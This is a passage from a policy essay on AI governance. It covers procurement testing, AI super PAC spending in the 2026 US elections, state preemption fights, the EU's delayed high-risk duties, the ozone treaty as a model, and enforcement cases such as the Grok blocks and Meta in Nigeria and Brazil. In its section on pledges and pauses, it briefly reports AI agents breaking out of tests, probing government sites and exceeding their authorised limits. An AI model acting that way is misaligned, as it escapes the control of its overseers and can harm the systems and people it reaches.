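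Larger agencies can set conditions when they buy a product, but they often lack the staff to test it. On the figures used earlier, the strict dosage test takes 2,500 hours for one product, and an agency that must repeat it after each of four updates a year would need about six full-time pharmacists. A central body such as CAISI could run each test once on behalf of all the agencies that use the product. Hospitals in different towns would then share one result, and a supplier could not offer an untested version to the towns that check least carefully.

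### Evidence that buying conditions work

The American AI rules are too recent to provide much evidence of their effect on suppliers' conduct, and a good study would have to separate that effect from what companies were already doing for private customers. Government purchases of other goods provide better evidence. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel (2014), in *Government green procurement spillovers*, compared Californian cities that required green standards for their own new buildings with similar cities that did not. Private developers later put up more certified green buildings in the cities with the requirement. Much of the effect seemed to come from local architects and builders who had acquired the necessary skills.

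The effects of procurement conditions can also outlast the contract. A 1965 presidential order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required American federal contractors to take active steps to hire minorities. In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, Conrad Miller (2017) followed workplaces as they gained and lost contractor status. The Black share of employees grew after a workplace became a contractor and kept growing after it stopped being one. Miller suggests the growth continued partly because employers had invested in better ways of screening applicants.

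Both studies involve many suppliers, most of them far smaller than a frontier developer, and conditions that any inspector can verify by visiting a building or counting employees. The closest equivalent for AI is probably a requirement that creates something lasting, such as a team at the supplier that investigates incidents. A company that hires such a team for a government contract may well keep it for its other customers, whereas it can delete a special filter as soon as the contract ends.

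## Keeping rules in force against lobbying and competition between states

In 2024 Colorado passed the first American law against discrimination by AI systems, but it never took effect. It covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a school place or medical care. Companies using them would have had to assess their effects every year, and developers to disclose how they look for bias. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026. In April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it, and the US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, according to The National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). On 14 May, before any judge had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mostly on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*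 (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

Companies and governments that dislike a rule can keep fighting it after it passes. They have five main ways to win.

| What happens to the rule | Where it shows in the record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The starting date moves, sometimes more than once | The EU's duties for high-risk AI |
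| Narrowing | Amendments exempt firms, or turn a duty to test into a duty to notify | Colorado's replacement law |
| Preemption (a national rule overrides state law) | National bills, lawsuits and funding conditions aimed at states | The executive order of December 2025 |
| A starved budget | Money and staff per case fall while the law stays the same | Congress's Office of Technology Assessment |
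| Replacement by pledges | Officials cite companies' promises instead of passing or using a law | The White House accord of September 2026 |

Underfunding is the hardest of these to notice, because nobody has to vote for repeal. In 1995, Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science, but never repealed the law that created the office. Less severe underfunding can do much of the same damage. If a testing body's budget stays at $10 million while the number of frontier models doubles, it has half as much to spend on each.

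### The money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in the November 2026 American elections. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.) Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First formed a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards.

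| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other AI safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The spending and results come from NDTV Profit, which published them when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that counts only $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 seats. The networks' own totals probably include money that the tracker does not assign to a congressional race.

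Money from the AI industry funds both networks. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a related nonprofit, because it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", WYSU (2026) reports. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending this money on elections. In a news report republished by Rep. Lieu's office, Public First's co-founder said that employees of OpenAI and Google gave too. According to the same report, the two sides are closer than their advertising suggests, since both accept some safeguards and disagree mainly about overriding state laws. Voters who wanted stricter rules were therefore relying partly on executives at one AI company to counter executives at another.

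The most expensive fight was a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

The side that spent more lost, and the winner held similar views, so the defeat does not prove that the industry can end a regulator's career, though some commentary treats it as proof. A person quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) took Leading the Future's silence after the vote as a sign that it knew it had not caused the defeat. The race may have hurt the network more than it helped, because OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million.

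After the primaries, both networks largely stayed out of close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, while $50.7 million had gone to primaries. The largest late spending supported Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, a state President Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on her by Stan's count, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

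### What a win rate measures

Of the 48 candidates backed by the Leading the Future network, 41 won, but most were running in safe seats, so the record is weak evidence that the network's spending changed results. If 40 of them had a 95% chance of winning without help and the other eight had an even chance, about 42 would have been expected to win even if the network had spent nothing.

The success rate of Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, depended heavily on which races it entered. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Its overall success rate was above 90%, yet about half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. Even a win in a close race is weak evidence that the spending worked, since the candidate might have won anyway. A better test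 would compare polls before and after the advertising, or similar candidates with and without the money.

Money spent on safe seats can still be useful to a donor, because the member who receives it will be in Congress next year and may take the donor's calls. Other politicians may avoid the subject of AI because they have heard about the $8 million spent against Bores, an effect that election results can't measure. But politicians don't always side with the donors who supported them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then came out for state AI rules that its donors oppose.

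### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan for *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). Managers usually got the rules they wanted. Few voters cared about takeovers, so politicians gained nothing by learning the details and deferred to managers' expertise. Business did worse once the public paid attention, because politicians could then win votes by opposing it.

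The AI networks' advertising fits this account. In Texas, an arm of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for the Republican Chris Gober that mentioned technology investment to "defeat China" but never explicitly mentioned AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior". In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 campaigns and found that an advertisement from the same network in Utah praised a Democrat because he had "fought back against MAGA". If the industry had been confident that voters liked its policy, it would probably have advertised it.

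By November, AI had become a prominent public issue. Two-thirds of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

Culpepper's theory explains the networks' withdrawal from close races better than it explains who won them. Democrats did well across the country, so Graham and other Republicans might have lost even if no AI money had been spent. Much of the anger was about data centres, and a voter worried about one being built nearby may never have heard of incident reporting. The wording of a safety law can therefore get little public attention even in a year when voters are angry.

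If the theory is right, companies will probably shift their effort to places that few voters watch, such as committee amendments, agency budgets and definitions. Their task is also easier there, because a federal bill needs both houses of Congress, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the President's signature, and opponents can stop it at any of these steps.

### From California's veto to the December order

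In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, report safety incidents, hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. According to the AI Now Institute, much of the industry fought the bill. OpenAI opposed it 15 months after its chief executive had told Congress that regulation was essential. Anthropic first objected, then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain. Eight Democratic members of Congress warned of harm to California's "innovation economy".

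Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than on how people used them. The law he signed a year later, SB 53, kept the safety plans and incident reports but left out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on dangerous releases.

The industry's allies then tried to stop states from legislating. In 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Its supporters later shortened it to five years and limited it to states that wanted federal broadband grants (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*). In July, after Republican governors and child safety groups objected, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (Reason, 2025) reports that a second attempt, through the annual defence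 bill, was failing by early December, partly because several Republicans thought it infringed on states' authority.

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot override a state law, because only the Constitution, a federal statute or a valid federal regulation can do that. The order instead pressured states to drop their AI laws. It set up a Justice Department task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging those laws in court, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money.

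The campaign has affected state legislation without winning a court judgment. In Utah the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, to drop a bill that would have made AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents, and he withdrew it. Colorado rewrote its law while the Justice Department's case was pending. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's. Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had repealed that law by then.

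The task force was only partly responsible for Colorado's retreat, since the legislature had postponed the law before the task force existed, and companies in the state had lobbied against the law throughout. Connecticut did not give way. Its governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the industry had asked for a veto. In Utah, Fiefia has since won a seat in the state Senate and plans to bring his bill back.

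### The position after the midterms

The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Fiefia objects that three years is "a lifetime in AI". The July bill would still stop states from adding requirements for developers on transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but would let them regulate how people use AI.

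Two weeks after the election, Trahan's office published a summary that replaces this with "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it protects people more than the federal one. If the federal law gave developers seven days to report an incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would stand, but the federal deadline would replace California's ordinary 15-day one. Deadlines are easy to compare, but it would be much harder to judge whether a state law is more protective if it requires faster reports of fewer kinds of incident. The bill's sponsors have yet to say who would decide.

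Companies reasonably complain about conflicting state laws. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel on 1 December that some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association's estimate that federal preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035 is less persuasive. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). Another common argument for preemption is that start-ups cannot afford lawyers in 50 states. This is a weak argument for preempting frontier laws, because no small start-up trains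 a model using more than 10^26 operations.

A federal law has no clear path to passage. Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte said in late November that Congress could still pass a bill before the end of the year. Democrats take over the House in January and want stricter rules, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the administration to be willing to veto any bill. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that governors of both parties asked Congress on 22 November to leave states their authority over consumers, workers and children. Two of the three speakers on the December panel doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year.

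The deadlock in Congress that makes a federal safety law unlikely has so far also stopped a federal ban on state laws. California's law is therefore in force, and New York's is due to take effect in January.

### Europe's postponement

The EU's AI Act puts its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides on loans. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. Chatham House attributes Europe's general shift away from safety rules to industry pressure, fear of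 an American backlash, and worries about growth. The high-risk duties were also delayed because technical standards were not ready.

A technical standard specifies what a company should measure and document, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish theirs by spring 2025, but they were far behind. Without standards, the maker of a hiring tool would have had to guess what counts as adequate testing, which explains why the high-risk duties were postponed while others were not. But the Commission could have written its own specifications instead, since the Act allows this when standards are late. Companies also supply many of the experts who draft the standards, so they have some influence over how long the delays last.

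**Industry lobbying.** In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the EU's AI Act. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one. The Act's technical standards were already late in July, so their lateness alone does not explain the reversal, although hopes of having them by August 2026 had faded between July and November. Chatham House cites a report that the digital industry's lobbying budget in Brussels had grown by more than half in four years, to $175 million, but this does not show that lobbying changed the Commission's position.

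American trade pressure was probably not the main cause of the delay. The Trump administration had called foreign technology rules an attack on American companies, and in August 2025 the President threatened tariffs over them. But that pressure would be expected to bring relief for the developers of general-purpose models, most of which are American. Their duties began on time in August 2025, and the Commission received its enforcement powers on schedule a year later. The companies that gained most from the delay make or use high-risk systems, and many of them are European.

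On this evidence, the late standards created the problem, and lobbying probably influenced the EU's decision to solve it by waiting. American pressure may have had more effect on how boldly the Commission uses its powers. The package also fits Culpepper's theory, because it loosened technical duties that few voters had heard of but banned AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent, which had caused public outrage. A legislature that wants to prevent the same delay can write a fallback into the original law, so that the regulator's own specifications apply automatically if the standards are not ready by a fixed date.

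### Would restraint hand the lead to a rival?

In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, rejected a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China", according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). This argument succeeds against a particular rule only if the rule slows American developers, China carries on regardless, the lost time matters for security, and it is impossible to bind both countries at once.

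Johnson was talking about stopping development, where the argument is strongest. The Justice Department applied it much more broadly, arguing in court that Colorado's discrimination law endangered America's position as "the global AI leader", according to Prentzel (2026) in *Justice Department joins Elon Musk's xAI in effort to block Colorado AI*. But a duty to check whether software rejects too many older job applicants would hardly delay the next frontier model.

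How much of its lead a country loses depends on whether the government delays release or training. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones on average. If the government reviews each finished model for a month before release, the American lead in released models falls to six months and stays there, because the developer can train the next model during the review. If the developer can't begin training a model until the last one has passed, a developer that makes five models a year loses five months each year, and the lead disappears in about 17 months. A state that restrains deployment and leaves development alone therefore gives up much less than Johnson's argument suggests. It may give up nothing in defence, since its own agencies can use a model that the public cannot buy.

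China also regulates its own AI companies. In *Techno-Federalism*, Wu argues that picturing the race as a contest between two governments hides how much technology companies in both countries help write the rules. Those companies benefit when officials see every domestic rule as an advantage for the other country.

The most serious part of the argument is that it is difficult to bind both China and the United States. Chatham House thinks China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models' weights and training, and that the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty. It expects real cooperation only after a crisis.

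### What the ozone treaty had

Governments overcame a similar problem with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but European producers kept selling them, and American companies complained of unfair competition. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required members to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned this into a complete phase-out. Every country eventually joined, and they have eliminated about 99% of the substances.

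DuPont, the American chemical company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had fought regulation for over a decade. It cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when the threat of new rules faded, but in 1986 it came out for international limits. The science had become more alarming after British researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, but DuPont also had commercial reasons. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that it expected to profit from more expensive substitutes, which customers would buy only if the law took the cheaper CFCs off the market. With American rules likely, it also preferred a treaty that restricted its foreign rivals.

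| Part of the ozone agreement | How it worked | What AI has |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | New chemicals did the same job at a higher price | Partly: a narrower or better guarded model can do many tasks, but buyers of frontier models want their extra capability |
| Trade limits on non-members | Members stopped buying CFCs, and later products containing them, from countries that stayed out | Partly: the United States limits sales of advanced chips, but no agreement offers to lift the limits for those who join |
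| Payments to poorer countries | A fund paid for their conversion, and they had ten extra years | No |
| A leading company that gains from the rule | DuPont expected to sell the substitutes | Partly: some developers ask for common rules, but their whole business is the product to be restrained |

The trade limits made staying out expensive. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), considers them central to the treaty's success, because each new member left the remaining outsiders with fewer customers. The payments mattered most for China and India, which planned to sell refrigerators to hundreds of millions of people. Both joined after members agreed in 1990 to set up the fund.

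American limits on chip sales punish China whatever it does about AI safety, so they give it no reason to accept safety rules. To follow the Montreal Protocol's example, the United States would have to offer China better access to chips in return for verified limits, and many in Washington would see that as giving up the American lead in AI. Such an offer is more likely to work with other countries. Many poorer governments care more about getting AI infrastructure than about writing their own rules, according to Chatham House, so a group of countries could offer computing power or models to those that adopt common safety duties.

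Scientists could also check compliance with the ozone treaty by measuring CFCs in the open air, a method that cannot detect unsafe AI training runs. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

A country can sometimes restrain its own companies before other countries restrain theirs. The American spray ban came nine years before the treaty and gave American producers a reason to want their competitors bound as well. AI developers might not react as DuPont did, because a company can more easily accept limits on 2% of its sales than on all of them.

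### Pledges and pauses

DuPont promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health, but it kept the right to decide which evidence was good enough. In early March 1988 three senators asked it to keep the promise, and it refused. Later that month, after a large scientific review had found ozone losses over much of the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

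AI companies' promises have the same weakness. Anthropic had pledged to pause development of a model if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed the pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). As in the argument about rival countries, a company that pauses alone may lose customers without making the world safer, because a less careful rival can release a similar model.

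Later that year, developers did pause, after their models had broken out of tests. In August OpenAI announced that it had halted for two weeks the training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters.

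Shelving a finished product costs money, so dismissing these steps as public relations would be unfair. They are also evidence against the claim that a pause would ruin a leading developer. But each company chose what to stop and when to start again, and OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its two pauses. Fear of government action may have contributed to these decisions, since the Commerce Department had shut down Anthropic's models in June and members of Congress were asking about the break-ins. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the companies' motivation was that fear and how much was their own alarm.

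On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord asks for some of what a good statute would require, and a company that has already hired an auditor will find it harder to claim that it couldn't comply with a law requiring one. But the accord could also make a statute less likely if members of Congress treat the problem as solved. Two weeks before the signing, Speaker Johnson was already saying that laboratories that wanted to slow down should simply do so.

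A legislature can give companies' pledges some legal force. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. The company may still rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A stricter law could require a company to give several months' notice before weakening a commitment, and forbid any weakening while officials are investigating one of its models. Because the law would apply to all large developers, a company that wanted to keep its commitments would have less reason to worry about rivals abandoning theirs.

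## What governments with weak institutions can do

California can hold frontier developers to their own safety frameworks partly because several are based there and its attorney general can sue them. Most governments deal with AI companies based abroad. Many also have few specialists, slow courts, a small market, or officials who give in to pressure.

These weaknesses limit governments in different ways. A government without specialists may still be able to block an AI system within a day, and slow courts weaken fines more than stop orders. A company may leave a small market rather than change its product, and a foreign company may have no local staff or bank account for a court to reach. Officials who are open to pressure can give up whatever the country's laws and the size of its market would otherwise have secured.

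Few countries are weak in all these respects. Indonesia is an important market, with over 280 million people, but few of them could test a frontier model. Uruguay has independent courts and relatively little corruption, but it is a small market, with only about 3.5 million people. Even two agencies of the same government can differ in these respects, as they did in Nigeria's dispute with Meta.

### What happened in five countries

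| Case | Power used | Time to effect | What the firm changed | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | Block on an online service | 3 days after the ministry began considering action | Promised safeguards and limits on some features | Access returned after 22 days, on conditions |
| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | Block on an online service | 8 days after the first notice | Confirmed new safeguards, which the regulator did not describe | Access returned after nearly two weeks |
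| Worldcoin, Kenya, 2023–25 | Government suspension, then court orders | 9 days after the public launch | Stopped collecting eye scans, later deleted them | Yes |
| Meta, Nigeria, 2024–25 | Fines and orders to change its conduct | 38 months of investigation before the main order | Nothing that outsiders have verified | One fine waived, the larger case unresolved in October 2025 |
| Meta, Brazil, 2024 | Temporary order under data protection law | 41 days after Meta changed its policy | Told users about AI training and let them refuse | Training resumed after 59 days, with restrictions |

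Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. By January 2026, people were using it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced conditional restoration of access*, Indonesia's ministry took up the matter on 7 January. It blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same within a day. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January.

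Malaysia's regulator sent X two notices before it blocked Grok. The regulator told Bernama, the national news agency, that X's replies dealt mainly with how users could report abuse and did not address the risks in Grok's design. According to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026), Malaysia lifted the block after X confirmed that it had added safeguards, but the regulator did not say which ones. Indonesia restored access on 1 February after X promised in writing to strengthen technical safeguards and restrict some features. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* reports that the ministry would keep checking for violations and block Grok again if it found any.

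The blocks by Indonesia and Malaysia were only part of the pressure on X. Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and by 15 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. British law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. Outsiders cannot tell how much X would have changed in response to the blocks alone.

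Worldcoin, which Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises to prove they are human and gives them cryptocurrency in return. It is more an identity scheme than an AI product, but Kenya faced the familiar problem of a well-funded foreign company moving faster than the country's regulators. The government suspended Worldcoin in August 2023, after crowds had queued to sign up. Later that month, a court barred it from processing new biometric data until judges had heard the case, according to JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023).

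The final ruling, in a case brought by the Kenyan campaign group Katiba Institute, did not come until May 2025. allAfrica's *Court Orders Worldcoin to Delete Kenyans' Biometric Data* reports that the judge found two main faults: Worldcoin had not carried out a proper data protection impact assessment, and consent bought with cryptocurrency was invalid. She gave the company seven days to delete the data under the data protection commissioner's supervision, and the commissioner's office later publicly confirmed the deletion, according to Techpoint Africa. Officials did not need to understand the scanner to see that Worldcoin lacked a proper assessment. The court's slowness also did little harm, because the company had to wait rather than the public.

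Meta kept operating in Nigeria throughout the investigation and legal proceedings against it. In July 2024, the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission fined Meta and its subsidiary WhatsApp $220 million for abusing Nigerians' data and treating them worse than users elsewhere. A tribunal upheld nearly all of the decision nine months later (FCCPC 2025, the commission's own account). The fine was about half a day's revenue for Meta. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free expression group, considered the accompanying orders more important, especially one to show users a consent screen that the authorities had approved in advance.

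Meta told a court that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Nigeria. According to Nairametrics' *FCCPC reacts to Meta's threat of exiting Nigeria over $220 million fine* (2025), the country's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) called this "a calculated move" to turn the public against it and did not back down. Techpoint Africa's *Meta, NDPC agree out-of-court settlement of $32.8 million fine* (2025) described the case as still unresolved that October.

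A second Nigerian agency, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission, backed down in its own case against Meta. In February 2025 it had fined the company $32.8 million and ordered it to get explicit consent before using people's data for targeted advertising. In October it signed a settlement whose terms stayed secret until the following spring. allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026) reports that the commission gave up the fine and promised not to start new proceedings over the same matters. In place of its specific orders, it accepted Meta's promise to use its "best endeavours" to improve its data protection, in line with duties the law already imposed.

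The commission's spokesman said that it wanted "to promote businesses, not to spoil businesses" and preferred correcting breaches to collecting fines. An association of data privacy lawyers says the commission had no authority to waive the fine, according to WeeTracker's *Secret Meta Deal Saw Nigeria Waive USD 32.8 M Fine* (2026). Both agencies faced Meta and its threat to leave, so Nigeria's dependence on the company cannot by itself explain why only one settled. The commission's wish to promote business may explain some of the difference.

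On 22 May 2024, Meta changed its privacy policy so that it could train AI on what people posted. On 2 July, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered it to stop using Brazilians' data for this purpose. If Meta did not comply, it faced a fine of 50,000 reais (then about $9,000) a day, roughly what it earned every two seconds. Campos Thomaz's *ANPD orders precautionary suspension of processing of personal data* (2024) notes that the order covered every Meta product and protected people who had never joined one.

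Meta still complied, agreeing a plan with the ANPD, which lifted the ban on 30 August. Users then received notices by email and in the apps, and could refuse to have their data used, according to Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024). Europeans had already received such notices, as the Brazilian legal site Migalhas points out. Meta therefore had the system ready and gave up little by extending it to Brazil. A weaker regulator may do well to demand what a company has already conceded elsewhere.

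### Why simple rules suit a weak regulator

To block Grok, officials had to establish that the images existed and were illegal under national law. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, attributes the speed of the three Southeast Asian governments partly to practice, since they had already blocked websites for pornography, gambling and illegal sales. Deciding whether the repaired product is safe takes more skill, because someone has to try to defeat the new safeguards. Indonesia and Malaysia relied on what X told them when they reopened access, and promised to monitor it. In Brazil, ANPD inspectors repeatedly tested Grok themselves.

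A regulator that attempts a full risk assessment without enough skill can do worse than one that doesn't try. Suppose companies offer ten AI medical assistants, eight safe and two dangerous. Each safe one is worth $5 million a year to patients, and each dangerous one does $50 million of harm. A skilled reviewer classifies 90% of products correctly, and an unskilled one 60%.

| Policy | Net benefit if a dangerous product does $50 million of harm | Net benefit if it does $10 million of harm |
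|---|---|---|
| Allow all ten | −$60 million | $20 million |
| Ban all ten | 0 | 0 |
| Skilled review | $26 million | $34 million |
| Unskilled review | −$16 million | $16 million |

Unskilled reviewers approve too many dangerous products and reject too many safe ones. Banning the whole category works better than unskilled review when the harm is severe, and approving everything works better when the harm is mild. In the severe case, a reviewer has to be right about 71% of the time to improve on a ban. This figure is based on invented numbers that leave out the cost of the reviews, which would make unskilled review look even worse.

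A regulator can enforce some useful rules without banning a product or employing technical experts. It could require a company to name a local representative, file its impact assessment, or show an independent laboratory's report before restoring a suspended feature. It could also have clerks run 300 standard requests for sexualised images of real people. If the product refuses all of them, the regulator can be 95% confident that the product complies with fewer than about one in 100 such requests. A determined abuser will find wordings that the clerks did not try, so the test measures protection only against ordinary misuse.

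### Lost services, evasion and censorship

Blocking a service also stops its harmless uses. When Malaysia blocked Grok, people who used it to translate letters lost access too. After the Brazilian order, Meta suspended its AI assistant in the country, according to the Spanish-language site TRPlane. Companies may also delay launches in countries that often block services, which would do the most harm where people have few alternatives.

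Governments usually block a service by ordering internet providers not to connect customers to its addresses. Customers can get round this with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country. Trajano warns that bans can push users into evasion and harmful content into less regulated places. A block may still help against casual misuse, because most people who would have made an image on a whim will not install new software to do it. But it cannot protect an Indonesian woman from someone abroad who gives Grok her photograph, so Indonesia also needed X to change the product for everyone.

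The most serious drawback of blocking is that a government can use the same kind of order to silence critics as to stop a harmful product. Nigeria blocked Twitter for seven months from June 2021, days after the company deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari. A West African regional court ruled in 2022 that the ban had violated freedom of expression. By then the government had restored access, after a deal with Twitter whose terms it has not published. A state with experience of blocking can restrain an AI company more easily, but its citizens also have more reason to fear that it will misuse the power.

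Legislators can reduce this danger without hiring specialists. They can require each blocking order to name the product, the law it breaks, the harm, and what the company must do to regain access. Where courts are slow, each order also needs an automatic expiry date. Legislators can also limit blocks to a product or a feature, as Malaysia did when it restricted Grok and left the rest of X available. These rules won't stop a government that ignores its own laws, but a published order at least lets journalists and foreign courts see what it did.

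### How much to leave to inspectors

Fixed rules leave corrupt officials fewer favors to sell, but they can also keep honest officials from using what they know. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan measured that loss in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), working with the pollution regulator in Gujarat. The regulator roughly doubled the inspection rate at half of 960 factories, but had to assign the extra visits at random.

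Factories that received the additional inspections met the pollution limits only slightly more often than the others. The researchers think the extra visits, which were assigned at random, went to the wrong factories. When inspectors chose for themselves, they concentrated on factories they expected to be very dirty. They visited some of these perhaps ten times a year, and half of all factories less than once a year. The regulator kept its most costly penalties for extreme polluters, and random visits found fewer of those. The researchers estimate that a visit the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. That estimate depends on their model of how the regulator picks its targets, whereas the experiment measured the small effect of the extra visits directly.

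The result counts against the assumption that officials in poorer countries use discretion mainly to collect bribes, but it does not show that fixed rules are bad in general. Random assignment helped in the audit trial because it stopped factories from choosing their own auditors, whereas in the inspection experiment it stopped officials who knew where the pollution was from choosing which factories to inspect.

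A government with weak institutions should probably let inspectors decide mostly for themselves which AI products to examine, while the law fixes what happens when they find a serious fault. In a unit that can run 40 tests a year, staff could choose 32 products and pick the other eight at random. If the random tests keep finding dangerous faults in products from a company that staff never choose to test, the head of the unit should find out why. Penalties should be automatic. For example, if an image tool fails the standard test, the company has to switch that feature off until the tool passes.

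A new AI regulator will lack the experience of Gujarat's inspectors, and its early choices may be little better than random. It can learn from complaints, which cost little to collect. But complaints will come mostly from people who are online, speak an official language and know that the regulator exists, so it should also ask hospitals, schools and women's groups what they are seeing.

### Relying on another country's regulator

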